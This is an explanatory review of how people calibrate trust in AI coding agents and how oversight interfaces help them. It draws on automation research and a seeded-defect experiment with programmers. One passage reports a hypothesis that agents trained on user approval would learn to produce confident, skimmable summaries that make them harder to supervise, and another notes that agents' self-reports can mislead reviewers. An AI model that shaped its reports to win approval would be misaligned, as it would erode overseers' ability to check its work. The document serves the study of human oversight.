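# Warranted trust in autonomous AI agents and the effect of oversight interfaces

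## What warranted trust in an agent means and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a shell for running commands, a web browser or a file editor. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the person to act on its answer, an agent takes the actions itself. Most evidence on how people supervise agents concerns coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so some findings may not apply to agents that book travel or handle email.

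A person who gives an agent a task has to decide how carefully to check the result. Using it unread lets the agent's mistakes through, but checking every line can take as long as doing the work. How much the person should rely on the agent depends on how dependable it is at that kind of task, which they usually cannot observe directly. They have to judge this from past experience, what the agent's software shows them, and perhaps the results of independent tests. Engineers and psychologists faced the same problem earlier with autopilots and factory control systems, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

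### One task, from request to self-report

*Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users, describes a developer who asks an agent for a like button. The agent reads the existing code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back something that "it believes works". Its closing message is a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did, and a developer who reads nothing else has no evidence independent of the agent. The developer could also check on the agent or intervene at several points between the request and the self-report. An oversight interface is any screen that a person uses to watch the agent, approve its actions, review its work or stop it.

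The earliest is the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and writes a proposal. The software normally blocks edits to the source code until the developer approves the plan. The developer can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send the agent back to planning, or approve it. When approving it, the developer also chooses how closely to supervise the edits that follow.

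A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, so adding the like button might produce one prompt for changing a page and another for running the tests. Current versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place. This is a form of auto-approve, a setting under which the agent acts without asking the person about each action. People seem to handle plans and prompts differently. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

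While the agent works, the developer can watch a live trace, which shows the steps of the run on screen. A trace usually mixes the agent's plan and commentary with the action log, the surrounding software's record of tool calls and results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the run as a cycle of gathering context, acting and verifying, which the developer can interrupt at any point.

After the agent edits the code, the developer can read the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new. Codex has a review pane where a person can comment on a single line or revert changes, according to OpenAI's documentation. The developer can also rerun the tests or write new ones, but tests cover only what somebody thought to check. If the button counts two likes when a visitor clicks quickly, and no test covers quick clicks, the agent has left a silent defect, an error that passes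 the checks provided and gives no visible sign.

The dashboard comes last and covers many runs at once. Observability tools collect traces, costs, errors and timings from agents and display them, often to somebody other than the developer who made the request. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement inside the company, where staff can use logs to audit what the agent did, and the agent stops for review before higher-risk actions. Plans and prompts come early enough to prevent damage, but the like button may have been live for a week before anyone opens a dashboard.

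### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Research on automation distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from the decision to rely on something, though people often use "trust" for both. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still cites for its definitions, treats trust as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine or another person expects it or them to help the person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. In the review's model, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

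Trust in an agent is a person's belief that it will do what is needed, and reliance is accepting the agent's work or letting it act without checking. A developer with a deadline may merge code that they doubt, while another may trust an agent and still read every line because a mistake in the payment system would be expensive. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), explaining about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

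Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", an explicit or implicit expectation about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. The developer who wants a like button expects the agent to make one that works, leave unrelated files alone and keep the company's passwords private. An agent can reliably meet one of these expectations but not another, so a question about whether someone trusts it should specify what they trust it to do.

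### What makes trust warranted

A person can trust a dependable agent for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their counterfactual test is whether the person's trust would change if someone changed how capable the system is.

Their example of unwarranted trust is trust based on a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so appearance and performance often go together. But a user who trusts a system because of its interface would keep trusting it if the developer substituted a worse model. That trust is unwarranted even while the model is excellent and the user comes to no harm. Likewise, distrust is warranted when it comes from the system's actual limitations. Warranted distrust is useful because it lets people use an imperfect system for the things it can do.

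Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a person's trust can come to reflect a system's real capability. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the system arrives at its result. The person must understand the system's true process, and that process must fit what they already consider good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from outward behaviour, such as a record on past cases, results on a test set or an expert's verdict, and is warranted only to the extent that the cases examined resemble future ones. A developer can gain intrinsic trust in a coding agent by reading its trace, if the trace reflects what actually produced the code and the developer knows what competent work would look like. A tally of the agent's last fifty tasks, including errors that surfaced later, can provide a basis for extrinsic trust.

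The counterfactual test also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust in a system, handicap the system or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues add that people must have something at stake, since asking them whether they trust a system on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

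Jacovi and colleagues' test concerns the cause of trust, while Lee and See's idea of calibration concerns its level. Lee and See consider trust well calibrated when it corresponds to what the automation can do. They call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. Jacovi and colleagues treat the two ideas as near equivalents, but trust can meet one condition without meeting the other. Someone who correctly guesses that an agent is right 90% of the time has calibrated trust, but nothing about the agent caused it. If someone's confidence rises and falls with the agent's real performance but is always 20 points too high, the performance causes their trust, but the trust is miscalibrated. Trust is warranted in the full sense that matters for delegating work only when the agent's actual dependability on the task causes the trust and the trust matches that dependability.

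Lee and See also ask how finely trust follows capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. When functional specificity is low, a person trusts every part of the system equally, even though it may handle page layouts well and database changes badly. For individual pieces of work, calibration means how closely a person's confidence matches the actual chance that the work is correct. A person can be well calibrated in this sense and still be of no use as a checker.

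### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the agent's work where it is right, and rejects or corrects it where it is wrong, case by case. Accepting wrong work or unsafe actions is overreliance. Rejecting good work, or needlessly redoing it, is underreliance. Two rates capture this:

- the share of correct work accepted, which is the number of correct pieces accepted divided by the number of correct pieces;
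- the share of wrong work caught, which is the number of wrong pieces rejected or corrected divided by the number of wrong pieces.

Both are necessary. A person who rejects everything catches every error, and a person who accepts everything never turns away good work.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) credits these rates to earlier research and objects that they don't show whether a person who agrees with correct advice recognised that it was correct or already held the same opinion. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer alone, then again after seeing the AI's advice, and count only the cases where either the first answer or the advice is correct, but not both. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. Relative self-reliance is how often the person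 keeps their answer when it is correct and the advice is wrong. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten used the older view and ten used this one.

The objection is sound for advice, but it is hard to act on with agents because there is usually no first answer to record. A user who asks an agent to build the like button does not build one first to compare with the agent's version. The two simple rates therefore remain the practical choice for delegated work.

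Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 90 of them correctly, and three people review the results. Ann accepts everything. Ben rejects ten results at random, which on average means one error and nine correct results. Carla examines the results and rejects six of the ten errors and five correct ones.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 90 of 90 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
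| Wrong work caught | 0 of 10 (0%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Right decisions | 90 of 100 | 82 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Errors left in accepted work | 10 of 100 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 4 of 89 (4.5%) |

Ann and Carla made almost the same number of right decisions, although Carla removed more than half of the errors and Ann removed none. Ben looks cautious, but the work he accepts has the same share of errors as the work Ann accepts. A simple check is to add the two rates. They total 100% on average for anyone who decides without regard to quality, however strict or lenient that person is. Ann's rates are 100% and 0%, Ben's are 90% and 10%, and someone who tosses a coin would average 50% and 50%. Carla's rates add up to 154%, and the excess over 100% reflects her ability to tell good work from bad.

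Leaving aside the time she spends reading, Ann does better than Carla only if sending back good work does more than 1.2 times as much harm as letting an error through. That may be true when the error is a cosmetic slip on a web page, but it will not be true when the error is a command that could delete a customer database.

Researchers can't tell from an acceptance rate alone whether users' trust is warranted. If 3% of commands were dangerous, users who approve 97% of permission prompts would be perfect reviewers if they refused exactly the dangerous commands, but would catch only about 3% of them if they refused at random. To tell these cases apart, researchers must know which pieces of work are wrong and have enough of them to estimate how often reviewers catch errors. With only ten errors, a reviewer who catches 40% in the long run will still catch six or more about one time in six. Many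 experiments therefore use seeded errors, which researchers plant so that they can count how many each reviewer catches.

Suppose the researcher asks the three reviewers, before each decision, how likely the work is to be correct. Ann and Ben say 90% every time. Carla says about 95% for the 89 pieces she accepts and about 45% for the 11 she rejects. All three are well calibrated, because 90 of the 100 pieces are correct, including 85 of the 89 Carla accepts and five of the 11 she rejects. All three also average about 90%, so an average trust score can't show that Ann's and Ben's answers lack resolution, meaning that they don't differ between correct and incorrect work.

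Schemmer and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment where 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with an AI's help. When the AI highlighted words to explain its verdict, people who had first been wrong switched to correct advice in 39% of cases, against 30% without the highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The highlights barely changed how often people resisted wrong advice. Average trust in the AI, measured by questionnaire, was 4.40 on a seven-point scale with highlights and 4.45 without, so it did not reflect the change in behaviour.

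An evaluation of a log, trace, dashboard or approval prompt should test whether it helps people tell good work from bad or only changes how confident they feel. These effects are easy to confuse because greater confidence alone can raise the overall score. If Ben stops rejecting work, his right decisions rise from 82 to 90, but he catches one error fewer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar real case. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

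Agents pose an added difficulty because their intermediate steps can look convincing whether or not the work is sound. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with agents on everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Involving people in planning and execution did not calibrate their trust in the outcome, and He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled the participants.

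## What human-factors research found about trust in automation

For decades, human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined how operators supervise automatic equipment. Lee and See begin their review with cases in which people relied on such equipment too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped.

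### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the information that can support trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does, including how reliably it has done particular tasks. Process is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the person is using it for that.

An operator learns about a machine's performance by using it and seeing the results, or from its reputation. To understand its process, the operator needs an explanation of its methods or enough observation to infer them. Knowledge of its purpose depends largely on whether the designers have explained their intentions to the operator. A developer might learn about a coding agent's performance by finding out which of its edits later broke, about its process by reading its traces, and about its purpose by checking in the documentation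 whether it is meant for unattended work on a live database.

People also infer one kind of information from another. A developer who has seen twenty good edits may conclude that the agent reads existing code carefully, and one who reads a sensible plan may expect a good result. These inferences can be wrong, and He and colleagues suspected that people who saw plausible plans in their experiment had made this mistake.

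According to Lee and See, trust that rests on several bases can be more stable than trust that rests on only one. That stability is an advantage only if the trust is warranted. Someone who understands why a machine failed may reasonably keep using it for other work, but someone who has faith in its makers may ignore a failure that should have changed their mind. In one field study Lee and See cite, operators' trust in new technology grew first from trial and error, then from understanding how it worked, and finally from faith. Logs and traces mainly show how a system works, so they cannot replace a record of outcomes.

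### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's difficulties. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the equipment and taking over when something goes wrong. In Bainbridge's view, both jobs require the knowledge and skill of someone who is running the process themselves.

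Operators' manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long period of just monitoring the process, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner would. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened and the process needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

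The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act before gaining that understanding.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

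The check is also difficult. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to confirm that they are right. The person can't repeat the computer's work in the time available, so they can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

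*Ironies of Automation* draws on earlier studies and industrial experience. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of its argument by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then making the system fail. Participants with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening, took longer to decide after the failure. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants' awareness suffered less when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This shift doesn't take months, so it could affect a developer in the first week of using an agent.

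One possible remedy is to automate only part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions. When it failed, operators who had stopped carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Coding agents automate this same part of the task, since they make the edits and run the commands.

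### Learning from a machine's failures

Whether experience with a machine helps people judge how closely to watch it depends on what they experience. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether people are less watchful when a machine's reliability is constant than when it varies. Twenty-four adults used a flight simulation in which they tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four meters for faults. When the software missed a fault, the participant had to notice that the meter's pointer had moved and press a key.

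Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The software caught 14 per block for some participants and nine for others, and for the rest it alternated between the two. After four blocks, participants whose software alternated were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software performed consistently caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the consistent-software group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

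When the software's reliability stayed constant, people whose software missed seven faults in every block were not measurably more watchful than those whose software missed two. Their checking therefore did not follow the software's actual reliability, although groups this small could hide a modest difference.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found the same pattern with 40 participants, and it emerged after about 20 minutes. They called it complacency, a term researchers use for insufficient checking of automation. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so complacency seems to depend on what else a person has to do. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, so some of the missed faults may reflect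 sensible priorities. Participants also had little chance to learn what they were missing, because the simulation confirmed correct responses but an undetected fault simply disappeared after ten seconds.

A general willingness to trust machines does not explain complacency either. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant and people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

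When people see automation fail, their trust can fall too far. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one. Telling them why the aid might err raised their trust and reliance, even when these were unwarranted. Explaining a failure can therefore restore trust without helping people judge whether the machine is good enough.

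Letting people see the automation fail during training has had better results. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the cause. The researchers warned all 24 students that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail during training, when it missed two of ten faults. In the test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid fail.

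When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups performed almost equally, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. But the lesson applied only to missed alarms. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did no more checking when the alarm was silent.

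Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar simulation with 88 students to compare the effects of good and bad experiences. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Of the students who had not seen it fail before, 20.4% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant difference. Trust ratings fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the level of students who had seen only correct diagnoses. The early failure also made students check more of the relevant readings, 97.4% compared with 92.0%.

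These results seem to conflict with Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself, which leads people to overlook problems the machine misses or follow its wrong advice. The student experiments showed only that people who had seen a particular kind of failure made fewer errors of that kind, at least on the same day, and some still made them. The experiments did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

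### When more information helps

Human-factors researchers call a display transparent if it shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the effect of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed several unmanned vehicles while software recommended a first- and second-choice plan for each mission. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander intended. Participants made better decisions when the display also gave the software's reasoning, and better still when it added predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Their trust also rose, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

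A systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance, without adding to workload, among operators who responded to a system's proposals or supervised it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its output, but they did not follow its good predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra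 information overloaded them.

The results may differ because of what people could do with the information. Mercado and colleagues' participants had information about the mission that the software lacked, so seeing its reasoning helped them spot what it had left out. In the apartment experiments, the clues to a bad prediction were in the apartment's description, which all participants could see, and showing the model's workings gave them more to read.

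People can fail to take in what a display shows even when it is complete. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students could open every reading they needed to check the aid's diagnosis. Eleven accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, and five of them had opened all the relevant readings. Four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in, although all five would have appeared to be careful reviewers in a click log.

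People also find a wrong answer harder to deal with than no answer. When an aid that has always been right stops working, people diagnose faults more slowly and somewhat less accurately, but their accuracy falls much further if the aid gives a wrong answer instead. This supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

### Alarms and repeated warnings

False alarms are a common reason people stop using automation. They are hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose one operation in 1,000 is faulty, and an alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off for 1% of sound operations. In 100,000 operations, it will go off for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 sound operations. Only about one alarm in 11 is genuine, so an operator who ignores the alarm will usually be right.

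Researchers who study warnings distinguish between responding to an alarm and assuming that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. False alarms and missed faults may affect these two responses differently, though Bahner and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how independent the responses are. A person may therefore dismiss a permission prompt as unnecessary while still assuming that the agent would ask before doing anything dangerous.

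People also respond less to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions. It fell less when the warning's appearance changed. But people who notice a warning may still misjudge it.

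Too many warnings at once can make people less likely to act on each one. A 2017 study of alert fatigue by Jessica Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computerised reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same patient visit. It also fell when more of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time, which would have suggested habituation. In that setting, removing redundant reminders would probably have helped more than redesigning them.

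### Supervising several machines at once

Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

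If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of a person's attention to review its work and assign the next task, fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. While one agent runs, the person can spend four minutes on each of five others and then return to the first. This schedule leaves no spare time, and if two agents finish together, one has to wait.

The estimate also depends on how long it takes to switch between agents. If the person needs two minutes to recall what each agent was doing, interaction time rises to six minutes and fan-out falls to 4.3, so the person can supervise four agents. Longer runs may not increase fan-out, because they usually produce more work to check. With 60-minute runs, fan-out rises to 16 if four minutes of attention is still enough, but it remains six if the time needed grows in proportion, to 12 minutes.

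The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how much attention a proper review requires. If it takes ten minutes to find the errors in a 20-minute run, one person can supervise only three agents. Someone who supervises six and spends four minutes reviewing each run may look twice as productive, but is not reviewing the work properly.

### What carries over to AI agents

If these findings apply to agents, developers will tend to check less after a long run of good changes, and a general warning that agents make mistakes will do little to prevent it. Seeing an error should make them more careful, but mainly with similar work, so a developer who finds a broken page layout may not read database changes more closely. A trace should be most useful to developers who already know what correct work looks like, or who know something about the project that the agent does not. Researchers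 can test these predictions by seeding errors in a coding agent's work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Delegating work gives people less practice at it, and watching instead of acting weakens their grasp of what is happening. Actions also arrive for approval faster than people can review them, which encourages quick approvals.

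Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect the agents too. If developers train AI systems on user approval as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The resulting agents would be harder to supervise, which would weaken approvals further.

The paper is a position paper, and some of its claims have more support than others. Experiments on earlier automation provide evidence for the out-of-the-loop problem. The evidence for a lasting decline among people who use AI is more indirect, and includes developers' own accounts and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about what training could do. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an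 agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way.

They also consider the objection that better traces and logs would solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but argue that people still need attention and judgement to use explanations, and that heavy use of agents may weaken both. Their proposals therefore include regular work without AI, breaks, and seeded errors to test reviewers. The experiments on training with failures give some support for using seeded errors, provided reviewers learn which ones they missed.

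The older research may also apply only partly to AI agents, because its participants supervised machines with narrow jobs. The flight-simulation software monitored four meters, and the students in the later spacecraft experiment trained on seven possible faults. A coding agent may change a page layout and then a payment system, so its record on one task may be a poor guide to how it will do on the other. Its errors may also take weeks to appear, while most failures in the simulators became apparent within minutes. In other respects, agents are easier to supervise. A developer can usually review code before anyone uses it, rerun the tests and reverse a bad change, while a pilot may have only seconds to act.

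Agents also change more than the machines in these experiments did. Even the alternating software in Parasuraman and colleagues' study only switched between two levels of reliability. A new model release can make an agent better at some tasks and worse at others, so a developer's experience with the previous version may no longer predict how well the agent will perform. The developer may then rely on the agent too much, or too little, for example by redoing work that the new version handles well.

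The older research also assumed that designers decide what a display shows. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that agents write much of what people read about their work. In the flight simulation, a meter's pointer moved when there was a fault, whether or not the software detected it, so participants could catch faults the software missed. An agent's self-report doesn't provide an independent check, because a mistake that affects the work can also affect the report. The action log is closer to the meter, because the agent does not write it.

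## Experiments on whether people catch agents' mistakes

Research on older automation predicts that people will check an agent less after it has worked well, and that seeing it fail will make them more careful, but mainly about similar failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's work and recorded what 36 programmers did before accepting it.

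The researchers began by interviewing 12 students and professionals who regularly used generative AI. The interviewees checked less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards, including one who started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People could also be active without checking anything. One described long exchanges with an AI that consisted of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. The researchers therefore recorded what participants in the experiment checked, as well as how active they were.

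### Six tasks, two with silent defects

Each participant used an agent to write six short Python functions, for jobs such as adding up members' bills. A brief listed the requirements. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. Before the participant could hand over a function, it had to pass a set of hidden tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic behaviour.

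The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and contained a silent defect in another two. In the remaining two, it contained a mistake that made the tests fail and a comment explaining the problem. The tasks came in two rounds, each with one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Their success depended heavily on the defect.

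| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
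| Attendance | Drops members from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The overall figure therefore depends partly on which defects the researchers chose. They would have found that people catch three-quarters of silent defects if they had used six tasks like billing, but hardly any if they had used six like conflicts. Dissanayake and colleagues did not see this spread when they piloted the tasks, and they caution that the overall results are specific to these defects.

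Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they answered 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying which code was wrong.

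Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects participants fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than people who rated themselves low, so a team leader would learn little from two developers' claims to have been careful. A developer who feels less thorough than usual, however, has a reason to look again.

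Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they caught the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, but software that measures activity would record this time as idle. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether a participant had caught the defect.

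### Where checking broke down

The billing function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds. If a gym charged a member $50 and then refunded it, the function would still return $50 instead of $0. Rerunning the example in the brief would not necessarily expose the error. Testing a cancelled charge would be sensible but would not expose it, because the function handled cancellations correctly. To catch the error, the participant had to test a refund or notice the mistake while reading the code.

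Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 tasks, checked a risk specific to the task in 40, and produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed the defect in two more by reading and editing the code directly.

The 43 misses break down as follows:

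- in six, the participant relied on the required tests alone;
- in 23, they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its code;
- in five, they tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect;
- in five, they produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant;
- in four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

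In 29 of the 43 misses, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, they fixed it about three-quarters of the time. The hardest step was working out what might be wrong, and an action log gives limited help with that. It can show that the agent edited the billing function and that the tests passed, but the reviewer still has to think of checking refunds.

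Some participants gave this step to the agent as well. One copied the instructions into the chat and asked it to handle edge cases, unusual inputs that often make code fail. Another had it write tests and then ran them. This can work, but only if the person knows which requirements the tests cover. A third noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the function treated capital and small letters alike, tested this, and saw the function fail.

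### Learning from results and from visible failures

Participants improved after seeing their results. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), and the improvement remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. The share who did some extra checking stayed at about 91%. The share who checked a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, although that change could be due to chance. The clearest change was in the share who recognised the defect, which rose from 31% to 54%.

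The feedback may have caused this improvement, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice because all participants saw their results. One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, began to suspect "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Such suspicion might not last in ordinary work, where tasks aren't designed to trick people.

Average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. People who missed a defect in the second round still gave an average rating of 3.94. Participants got better at finding defects but not measurably better at judging whether they had missed one.

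Visible failures had a less certain effect. Overall, participants caught nearly 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. But they fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks differed in difficulty. The difference remained after they adjusted for difficulty.

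If the effect does fade that quickly, the result differs from that of Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, in which students who had seen one wrong diagnosis were still more careful after 20 correct ones. This may be because those students later faced another wrong diagnosis, while the coding participants faced a different kind of error. The visible failures in the coding task were crude, such as a function that returned nothing, and the tests exposed them. Repairing such a failure gives little practice in thinking of a refund test. From the results between rounds, participants learned that code they had accepted was wrong. Developers may therefore learn more from hearing about bugs they missed than from watching tests fail, though confirming this would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

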